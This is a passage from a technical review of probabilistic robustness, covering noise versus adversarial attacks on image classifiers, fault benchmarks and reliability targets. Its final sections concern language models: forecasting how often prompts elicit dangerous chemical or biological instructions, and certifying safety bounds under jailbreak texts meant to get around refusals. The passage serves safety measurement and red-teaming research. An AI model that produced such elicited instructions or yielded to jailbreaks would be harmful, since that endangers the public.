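So if its boundaries were flat, a network that withstands every change of length r would make almost no errors under noise ten times as long. But making almost no errors under noise doesn't show that a network can withstand an attack. Noise in the first row will never cause an error in practice, yet an attacker who can make a change of the same length can always cause one.

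No simulation would find this error either. With the threshold that Webb and colleagues used on MNIST, multi-level splitting reports zero for any probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. They concede, partly because of such misses, that the nearest counterexample may matter more against an effective adversary than how common counterexamples are.

### Random directions and partly random attacks

Real networks have curved boundaries. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much a boundary can curve before the comparison fails. They considered how far an image must move along a random direction, forwards or backwards, before its label changes. In d dimensions, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/√d towards the boundary, so the image must move about √d times as far as in the shortest attack.

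They also considered an attacker who is partly random. Chance picks m directions, and the attacker then finds the best change that combines them. Since m random directions together contain about √(m/d) of the direction that points at the boundary,

distance needed ≈ √(d/m) × minimal adversarial distance

With m = d this is an ordinary attack, and with m = 1 it is a random direction. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the smallest one that works without the restriction, and that may still be too small to notice. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a network with adversarial examples very close to its inputs is also vulnerable to noise that is "overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial".

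For curved boundaries, they prove that the law holds up to constant factors if the boundary is flat enough. They measure flatness by the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its most curved point. When m is 1% of d, its radius must be at least about 500 times the minimal adversarial distance. The requirement becomes far stricter as m falls towards 1.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four networks, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 random images per network and values of m between a quarter and a hundredth of d. On average, the measured distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted distance. The tests stopped well short of m = 1, so they support the law better for partly random attacks than for pure noise. Fawzi and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where three classes meet, but they did not measure the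 curvature itself.

One of their demonstrations used non-random directions, allowing only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and resized across a photograph. The space of these combinations had about 228 times fewer dimensions than the photograph, but they still found a faint pattern of words in it that made a network label the photograph "pineapple".

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extended the analysis from random directions to noise distributions. For linear classifiers with random weights, the amount of uniform or Gaussian noise needed to change the label also grows as √d times the distance to the boundary. Experiments on deep image networks agreed with the predicted bounds.

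### Predicting the nearest error from noise

The formula for a flat boundary also works backwards. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors with probability v(x), the nearest error should be at a distance of

d(x) = −σΦ⁻¹(v(x))

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to ask whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54. If that noise causes errors 1% of the time, a flat boundary would be 0.23 from the image, so an adversarial example 24 times closer than the typical noisy image needs no special explanation. In three dimensions, the same noise has a typical length of 0.17, so the boundary, still 0.23 away, would be farther than the typical noisy point.

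They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies caused errors, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line expected for a flat boundary. Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the tolerated σ and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had more effect on σ, and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, with errors further away than expected from its σ.

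The estimate takes little compute, because 10,000 noisy copies are enough to measure a 1% error rate to within about 10% of its value, and an inaccuracy of that size changes the predicted distance by less than 2%. Its weakness is that it assumes the decision boundary is flat. Randomised smoothing turns the same expression into a guarantee, but only for the smoothed classifier.

The estimate can be very wrong for the network itself. Suppose a network errs on every input more than 5.71 from a CIFAR-10 image and on none closer. Noise with σ = 0.1 exceeds that length 1% of the time, so the formula puts the nearest error at 0.23, when it is actually about 25 times as far away. The estimate can also be too large, because a tiny region of errors can lie very close to an image without measurably affecting the error rate.

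For *noisy* images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if noise causes errors with probability v(x) below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(v(x)) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. In the case just described, a typical noisy copy has a length of 5.54, so it is 0.17 from an error, within the limit of 0.23. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance from a noisy copy to an error by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The distances for the five networks they studied were close to the limit, so these networks could hardly become more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise.

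The flat-boundary estimate can still be far off for a single image. For one ImageNet photograph, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, so the estimate put the nearest error with that label at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, with the label "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary at that distance were flat, 38% of noisy copies would be labeled "indri".

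### Exceptions and later work

An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks did not follow the pattern. It resists small changes but classifies noisy images less accurately than an ordinary network. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. With pepper noise, which changes scattered pixels completely, it classified 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

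Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to round pixel values to black or white. If the threshold is at 0.5, an attacker limited to 0.3 per pixel can't move any black or white pixel across it. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has no such limit and pushes about 5% of pixels across, or about 37 in each image. The network's robustness depends on the shape of the perturbation set, which is different for Gaussian noise.

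In the same paper, Ford and colleagues suggest using accuracy in Gaussian noise as a quick check on claims of adversarial robustness. They tested six kinds of published ImageNet defence, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already shown to hinder the search for adversarial examples without removing them. None improved accuracy in the noise. A defence that fails the check deserves suspicion, but the MNIST network would also fail it, even though it is robust to small changes.

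Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, distinguished adversarial errors from ordinary ones in an artificial visual task where they could approximate unlimited training data. The ordinary test errors were mostly near the true class boundary, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial examples existed almost everywhere, and the network's mistakes on them were often obvious. Restricting the changed images to ones the task itself could produce reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

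So a network can be very accurate on the images it is meant for and still make errors on images just outside that set. This is compatible with Ford and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples are linked to errors on noisy images rather than clean ones. The success of noise training also supports that link, at least for this task.

### Noise of the same size can do very different damage

So far the noise has been independent on every pixel. Many real changes are not. Fog lightens a whole image together, and a moving camera smears all edges the same way. For a flat boundary, the violation probability is

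v(x) = Φ(−r/s)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the one direction that points at the boundary. If the noise is confined to m directions, including that one, and keeps the same typical length, then s grows from σ to σ√(n/m). For noise typically as long as the shortest attack, this makes the violation probability Φ(−√m). It is 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ when m is 3,072, but 0.08% when m is 10 and 16% when m is 1.

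The effect of uniform noise depends on direction in a similar way. Suppose an attacker can just reach the boundary by changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255, and the noise on each value is independent and uniform between −8/255 and 8/255. If all pixel values affect the result equally, the boundary is 12 standard deviations of the noise away, and the violation probability is below 10⁻³¹. If only one pixel value matters, the noise has a 44% chance of moving that value more than 1/255 in the wrong direction and crossing the boundary. The minimal adversarial distance in the ℓ∞ norm is the same in both cases.

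A violation probability therefore depends on the distribution as well as the network. Wang and colleagues accept that it is usually impossible to model exactly the changes a network will encounter. They advise choosing a distribution that covers every change of concern, such as a heavy-tailed one if large changes matter, or random rotations if the network's answer shouldn't depend on orientation.

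They tested how much the exact choice of noise distribution matters in training, using small MNIST networks with one hidden layer. They trained four networks on uniform noise of up to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 per pixel, one on Cauchy noise with a scale of 0.5, and one without noise. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that it has no finite variance. They then tested all six networks on uniform noise of up to 0.7. Training on stronger noise reduced errors under strong noise, often by more than a factor of ten, but somewhat lowered accuracy on unchanged images. The network trained on Cauchy noise also did reasonably well.

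Wang and colleagues conclude that developers don't need to know the precise distribution. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because it covers only training on Cauchy noise and testing on uniform noise. At a scale of 0.5, half of all Cauchy changes to a pixel are larger than 0.5 and 39% are larger than 0.7, so the training included changes at least as severe as any in the test. If a network were trained on mild uniform noise and tested on Cauchy noise, many of the changes would be far outside its training range. *PRBench*, which tests networks under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, covers more combinations, but all three kinds of noise change each pixel independently.

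The strength of the noise also affects how well scores carry over to new images. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on Gaussian noise and tested each at the strength used in its training:

| σ | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

At σ = 0.25 the gap is 37 points, larger than the 27-point gap that Wang and colleagues measured under attack. They found small gaps under noise, but they used milder noise, and their finding does not extend to noise this strong.

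### Benchmarks of named image faults

Another way to choose a distribution is to list faults that cameras and weather produce. Hendrycks and Dietterich published such a benchmark in 2018, with 15 faults, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five severity levels. A network's average accuracy over all of them is one minus a network-wide violation probability, under a distribution that weights every fault and level equally.

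Ford and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on the benchmark. The table below gives accuracies for three of them, averaged over the five levels. The network in the last column was trained on Gaussian noise with σ of up to 0.1. The overall average leaves out Gaussian noise. Shot noise is the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixel values. The fourth network, trained on Gaussian noise with σ of up to 0.4, averaged only 74.7% over the benchmark.

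| Fault | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Lower contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average over the benchmark | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

In the table, both kinds of robust training improve the average by almost the same amount, but they make networks much less accurate in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast level, the ordinary network is right on 85.7% of images, the adversarially trained one on 55.3% and the noise-trained one on 19.4%.

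Because the faults differ so much, the ranking of the networks depends on the weight given to each fault. Suppose a camera's only faults are shot noise and low contrast. The noise-trained network is better if shot noise accounts for more than about half of the faults, and the ordinary one is better otherwise. Equal weights are convenient for comparing research papers, but they are a guess about how often each fault occurs in any particular camera.

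Seemingly irrelevant details, such as file format, can affect a network's accuracy as much as the choice of fault. The public ImageNet version of the benchmark stores its images as JPEG files, which adds compression marks that people can barely see. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on noise against the most severe Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise directly, but only 10% when they used the compressed files.

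### When nobody knows the distribution

A tester who can't justify any single distribution could look for the worst one within reason. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, a different team from the one that ran the MNIST test, define a score of this kind, called NPPR. At one input it is

NPPR(x) = min over ω in P of the probability that f(x + δ) = y, with δ drawn from ω

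Here P is a set of admissible distributions, all of which stay within the perturbation set, and the minimum is strictly an infimum. Averaging over inputs gives a score for the whole network. If P contains the distribution that a tester would otherwise have assumed, then

adversarial accuracy ≤ NPPR ≤ accuracy under the assumed noise

NPPR depends on which distributions P contains. If P contains every distribution, including those that always produce the same change, the worst one puts all its weight on an adversarial example, and NPPR equals adversarial accuracy. If P contains only uniform noise, NPPR equals accuracy under uniform noise.

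To estimate the score, the team searches for a damaging distribution in four steps:

1. A small auxiliary network sets the parameters of a mixture of Gaussian distributions, usually with seven components. Depending on the version, the mixture is the same for every image, or it depends on the true label, the image or both.
2. The method draws a coarse, low-resolution pattern from the mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and squeezes it into the perturbation set.
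3. Training adjusts the mixture to reduce the classifier's margin for the right answer on training images. The classifier itself doesn't change.
4. The method draws patterns from the finished mixture for test images and counts how often the classifier is still right. It uses only images that the classifier gets right without any change.

The table gives some results for the version in which the mixture depends on both the image and the label, with each pixel value changed by up to 16/255.

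| Network and dataset | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | NPPR estimate | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 95.2% | 92.3% | 53.2% | 0.0% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the learned distribution causes errors about eight times as often as uniform noise of the same maximum size. A tester who assumed uniform noise could therefore greatly underestimate the error rate if the real changes are smooth patterns.

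The team presents NPPR as a lower bound on a network's robustness. The definition guarantees this bound for the distributions in P, but the estimate doesn't. The search may miss the worst distribution, so the estimate, like one from an attack, can be higher than the true minimum.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* includes a theorem that letting the distribution depend on the image can only lower the true minimum. In a test on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, however, the estimate was 73.3% with one mixture for all images and 84.2% when the mixture depended on the image. It was 64.9% when the mixture depended only on the label, more than 11 points below the estimate when it depended on both the image and the label. The paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives more conservative values is therefore wrong for these figures.

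The auxiliary network also has a large effect on the estimate. It relies on image features computed by another classifier. The estimate for ResNet-18 is 76.3% with features from ResNet-18, but 86.4% with features from ResNet-50. In the table, each network supplies its own features, which largely explains why ResNet-50 looks ten points more robust. When both are tested with ResNet-50's features, they are less than half a point apart. A fairer comparison would run several searches for each network and keep the lowest estimate.

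The learned patterns may not resemble anything a sensor produces. The search learns from images and the classifier's responses to them, without recordings of real noise. Its set P is limited to smooth patterns from a few Gaussian components, which are convenient to optimise, and a pattern that exploits this classifier's weaknesses may never arise by chance. Tests with measured sensor noise would show how pessimistic the score is.

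For a short list of known faults, a tester can find the exact worst case without a search by measuring accuracy under each fault and reporting the lowest. In the full benchmark results of Ford and colleagues, the lowest accuracies are 51.1% for the ordinary network, 68.8% for the adversarially trained one and 58.9% for the noise-trained one. The adversarially trained and noise-trained networks have about the same average accuracy, but the adversarially trained one is about ten points better in the worst case.

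### Which measure fits which threat

The right measure of robustness depends on how much control the attacker has over the change to the input, and on what the tester knows about the distribution of random changes. The table assumes a fixed input.

| Source of the change | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Chance, with a known distribution | Violation probability under that distribution |
| Chance, with an unknown mix of known faults | Highest violation probability among the faults |
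| Chance, with an unknown distribution | Highest violation probability over a justified set of distributions |
| An attacker who can only try random changes | Violation probability and the number of tries |
| An attacker who can optimise within m random directions | About √(d/m) times the minimal adversarial distance |
| An attacker who can optimise freely | Minimal adversarial distance, or whether it exceeds ε |

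The success of an attacker who can sample but not optimise depends heavily on how large a change is permitted. For a CIFAR-10 image near a flat decision boundary, random noise 20 times as long as the shortest attack succeeds about once in 360 tries. Halving the length of the noise lowers this to about once in 67 million, although an optimising attacker would still have ten times the length needed. A small violation probability protects against an attacker who only samples, provided that the tester measured it under the distribution the attacker will use. The attacker may use blur or fog instead of pixel noise, so the tester should check several distributions and rely on the worst result.

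The protection also depends on whether an attacker can see the network's scores. Multi-level splitting uses only random moves and these scores to find errors that are far too rare for plain sampling to find. An attacker who can see the scores can run the same search.

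## From a violation probability to failures in use

Anyone who knows how often a system will run can turn a violation probability into a forecast of failures. If each use fails with probability V, then over n uses

expected number of failures = nV

probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − V)ⁿ

If V = 10⁻⁶, a million uses produce one failure on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Lowering that chance to 1% requires a V of about 10⁻⁸. A manufacturer can compare the expected number of failures or the chance of at least one with the risk it is willing to accept, which it can't do with a verdict of "not robust".

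The second formula, unlike the first, assumes that the uses are independent. A camera on a moving vehicle takes many nearly identical pictures in a row, so its errors may come in runs. If each run lasts for 100 pictures, a million pictures still contain one error on average, but the chance of any error falls to about 1%. A run of that length is long enough to affect the vehicle's steering.

### The same average for different users

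A network-wide violation probability of 10⁻⁶ can mean a probability of 10⁻⁶ at every input, or 1% at one input in ten thousand and zero at the rest. For a million fresh inputs, the forecasts are identical. They differ when people use the same input repeatedly, as when a phone checks its owner's face. A user who submits input x to the network k times, with independent noise each time, meets at least one failure with probability

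1 − (1 − v(x))ᵏ

For 100 uses each, this gives:

| Chance of at least one failure | Equal risk at every input | Risk concentrated on one input in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| User with an ordinary input | 0.01% | 0% |
| User with a fragile input | – | 63% |
| Average over all users | 0.01% | 0.006% |

The average user is slightly safer when the risk is concentrated, but a limit on the risk to any one person would rule out the second network. A test on 1,000 random inputs would probably miss the problem, since there is a 90% chance that none of them are fragile.

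### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

The forecast also depends on the distribution of inputs the system receives in use, which software engineers call the operational profile. This may differ a great deal from the distribution in the training set, because developers often collect similar numbers of examples from each class so that the network learns every class.

Suppose half the scans in a dataset show a disease, and a network errs on 0.1% of diseased scans and 2% of healthy ones. Its error rate on the dataset is 1.05%. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, its error rate is 1.98%. If the network instead erred on 2% of diseased scans and 0.1% of healthy ones, its error rate would still be 1.05% on the dataset but 0.12% in the clinic.

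Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combined the operational profile with violation probabilities. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from that cell. The sum λ is the probability of misclassification per input. The method has four steps:

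1. Choose cells smaller than the distance between data points with different labels, so that each cell should have a single true label.
2. Estimate the profile by placing a smooth bump of probability on each data point and adding the bumps together.
3. Sample inputs uniformly within each cell and count the errors.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.

The researchers tried this on three artificial datasets of points in a square, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so they first compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers. They then divided this smaller space into cells and estimated error rates in only the most probable ones, using multi-level splitting. At the speeds they report, this takes about 20 hours for 170,000 MNIST cells and 43 hours for 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells.

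| Dataset | Error on test set | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points in a square, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points in a square, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

On MNIST, weighting by the profile cuts the estimate to about a third, because the network errs less in the cells where digits are most common. On CIFAR-10, the weighting makes almost no difference. Both profiles come from the research datasets, so the figures don't describe any system in use.

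The results for the artificial datasets look too good. The method assumes that its data come from the operational profile. If the test points do too, the ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of λ, yet for the sparse dataset it is almost ten times the weighted estimate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cell averages to robust networks, but a more likely cause is how the method treats cells that contain no data. It takes the network's own majority answer in each of these cells as the true label, so if the network gets a whole region wrong, its errors there count as correct answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that using the majority answer as the label is a strong assumption where such regions exist.

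The confidence limits also seem too narrow. For the main example, the paper lists a mean of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper limit of 0.4899%. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the mean, which would give a limit of about 0.88%. The published limit fits only if 0.000004 is actually the standard deviation, or was used as one by mistake.

### Tests on robots

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method and applied it to two robots. One is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a water tank and has to recognise six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. The other is a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs.

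To save computation, they pick k images at random from the dataset, estimate the violation probability around each, and weight each result by the profile's estimated density at that image. This seems to count the profile twice. If the dataset represents the profile, as they assume, common inputs already appear more often in the sample, so a plain average would be correct.

The error can be large. Suppose 90% of inputs are of a common kind with a violation probability of 1%, and 10% are of a rare kind with a violation probability of 10%. The true average is 1.9%. If the two kinds occupy regions of equal size, the double weighting gives 1.1%, because it gives the rare kind almost no weight.

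Adversarial training lowered the estimated probability of misclassification for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the underwater vehicle. For the ground vehicle, it reduced the average precision of sign detection from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. The same trade-off appears in *PRBench* when misclassified images count as failures.

The profile also matters when a developer looks for errors to fix. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that a search for adversarial examples that ignores the profile may waste effort on inputs that rarely occur. They propose searching for "operational" adversarial examples, which are relatively likely to occur in use. This advice would be dangerous against an attacker, who can choose the rare inputs.

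### From an accepted risk to a target for the network

For conventional safety-critical software, engineers often state reliability as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the software fails when called on. The equivalent for a classifier is the probability of misclassification per input. Targets for a whole vehicle may use other units, such as deaths per mile. Dong and colleagues cite studies that set a target for self-driving cars of being as safe as human drivers, or a hundred times as safe.

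They also list several principles that regulators use to decide how much risk is acceptable:

- British law requires operators to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, taking into account the cost and effort of reducing it further.
- French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The American rule for new medical devices is similar.
- Under the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, a new system must not significantly raise the risk of death for the part of the population whose natural death rate is lowest.

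None of these gives a failure rate for an image classifier directly. Engineers can derive one with a fault tree, a diagram that traces how component failures combine to cause an accident. Suppose an operator accepts the underwater vehicle coming too close to a pipeline on one mission in 1,000. This happens only if the camera system and a backup acoustic system both fail, and the backup fails on one mission in 100. If the two fail independently, the camera system can fail on at most one mission in ten. If it takes 10,000 independent pictures per mission, and misclassifying any one of them can make the system fail, the network can misclassify at most about one picture in 100,000.

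To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need to test about 300,000 pictures, drawn independently from the operational profile, without an error. The calculation allows too many errors if the same murky water confuses both systems, and too few if a single wrong picture does no harm because the vehicle compares several.

Dong and colleagues built a fault tree for the underwater vehicle but did not set a numerical target. They suggest using the safety record of human divers and remote operators as the benchmark, but note that the data may not exist. In 2021 they also considered existing safety standards unsuitable for systems with learned components. The case study therefore shows how to derive a target, but not whether the vehicle meets one.

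### What takes the place of noise in a language model

A language model receives a text, called a prompt, and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth.

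*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a random answer to the prompt shows a given behaviour. Mathematically, this is a violation probability v(x), where x is the prompt. Its average over prompts corresponds to V, and the share of prompts for which it exceeds τ is 1 − ProbAcc(τ). The largest elicitation probability corresponds to an attacker who chooses the prompt but does not control which answer is sampled.

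A pass-or-fail result is even less useful for language models than for image models. Language models usually compute token probabilities with softmax, which gives every token a positive probability, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, every possible answer has some chance of appearing. Every prompt then fails a test of whether a harmful answer is possible, and prompts differ only in how probable a harmful answer is.

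The analogy with image noise also fails because drawing a new answer doesn't change the prompt, so nothing corresponds to the distance from an image to the nearest error.

A slightly noisy image also keeps its original label, whereas a person or a classifier has to judge every new answer. When harmful answers are rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber them. If one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, about 99% of the flagged answers are harmless.

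Finally, unlike camera noise, prompts can depend on the network's earlier outputs. Someone who gets a refusal can try again or rephrase the request, so the distribution of prompts may change once a model is in use.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The randomness can also come from the prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) always took the most probable next token, so each prompt had one fixed output. They drew prompts at random and estimated how often the model produced a chosen token. This is closer to the image problem, but the prompts come from a whole distribution rather than a small region around one input.

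They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution to get reference values. For each model and distribution, they selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimation method a budget of 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling would almost never produce any of these tokens.

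Two of their methods use importance sampling, drawing prompts from a new distribution that makes the target token more likely:

probability = average over prompts drawn from q of [ p(x)/q(x) × 1{target token appears} ]

where p is the original distribution and q is the new one. The main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, examines the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes just before it scores the tokens. It splits each prompt's activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the first part from one prompt with the second part from another. From 65,536 prompts, this gives 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the target.

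Importance sampling was more accurate than the decomposition, and both were better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that use activations, because importance sampling has to find a prompt that produces the target. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating hashes as random.

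The ranking depends on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton used one that gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which a developer who needs an estimate would not have.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared the methods on the same benchmark without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while the decomposition tended to overestimate. They also tested a version of multi-level splitting that moves through the space of activations instead of prompts. When errors in both directions were penalized about equally, this version beat all other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and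 tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the decomposition did better because it errs on the high side.

Splitting in activation space needs a formula for the distribution of activations, which Parulekar and Liu fit to samples. If the formula is wrong in the tail, more computation won't correct the estimate. They trace some severe underestimates, mostly for hexadecimal prompts, to this problem. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because an output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

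These experiments differ greatly from failures in use. Their prompts consist of independently drawn tokens, unlike real requests, and the event is the output of one particular token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton note that the behaviours people worry about usually involve long answers or actions in the outside world.

### Forecasting failures from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied full-size models and more realistic requests. They wanted to predict from a few hundred prompts what would happen over many thousands. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

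1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of this risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and a small test may include none of them. The researchers therefore extrapolate from the worst prompts in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n, −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, and they fit this power law to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

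Suppose the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 0.1%. The negative logarithm of the probability falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter with each further factor of ten, the one-in-10,000 prompt should have a probability of about 0.6%, and the one-in-100,000 prompt about 2%.

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than the probability of any harmful answer. The paper compares its forecasts with those from a log-normal curve fitted to the whole test set. The errors below are averages in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

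| Quantity forecast | Fit to the worst prompts | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The new method is clearly better, but an error of 1.3 powers of ten is still a factor of 20. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 in use, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

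A smaller experiment measured more directly whether the model gave useful instructions, by drawing at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checking for a keyword that indicated such instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

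The method assumes that risk rises smoothly from the worst prompts in the test to the much worse ones outside it. It would fail on the earlier example, where one input in ten thousand has a 1% risk and the rest have none, because a test that misses the fragile inputs contains no trend to extrapolate. It also assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that distribution or attackers who adapt their prompts. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, but they note that models in use answer billions of requests a day.

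### Certificates for language models

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) try to prove limits on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt when its answers are sampled at random. Plain sampling gives an upper limit on this probability, but the lower limit is zero if none of the sampled answers is harmful.

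Searching for harmful answers and adding up their probabilities gives a better lower limit on the probability of harm. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which the model supplies. If the search finds two different harmful answers with probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷, the total probability of harm is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. The search can stop extending an answer as soon as its beginning is harmful, because every continuation then counts as harmful too.

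Pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with harmful answers guides the search, but the probabilities are calculated from the original model. A poor direction therefore weakens the lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer but doesn't make it wrong, provided the judge of harmfulness is correct. A lower bound can prove that a prompt is risky, but it can't prove that one is safe, because a bound near zero may only mean that the search missed the harmful answers.

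A safety case needs an upper limit on the probability of harm. *C-SafeGen* (2026) provides one at a stated confidence level for a given configuration of the model, and can identify which configurations keep the risk below a chosen threshold. A second model, a guardrail, scores how unsafe each answer is, so harmful answers that the guardrail misses don't count towards the limit.

*Lumos* (2025) gives lower and upper limits on the probability of a safe answer. It tested two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on ten prompts, combining each with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's refusals. For Qwen, the certified probability of a safe answer was at least 79.1% on the best prompts and at most 20.9% on the worst. The upper limit proves that the model is usually unsafe on the worst prompts under such attacks. The lower limit still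 allows up to 209,000 unsafe answers in a million on the best prompts, so it is far too weak to support a target like 10⁻⁶.
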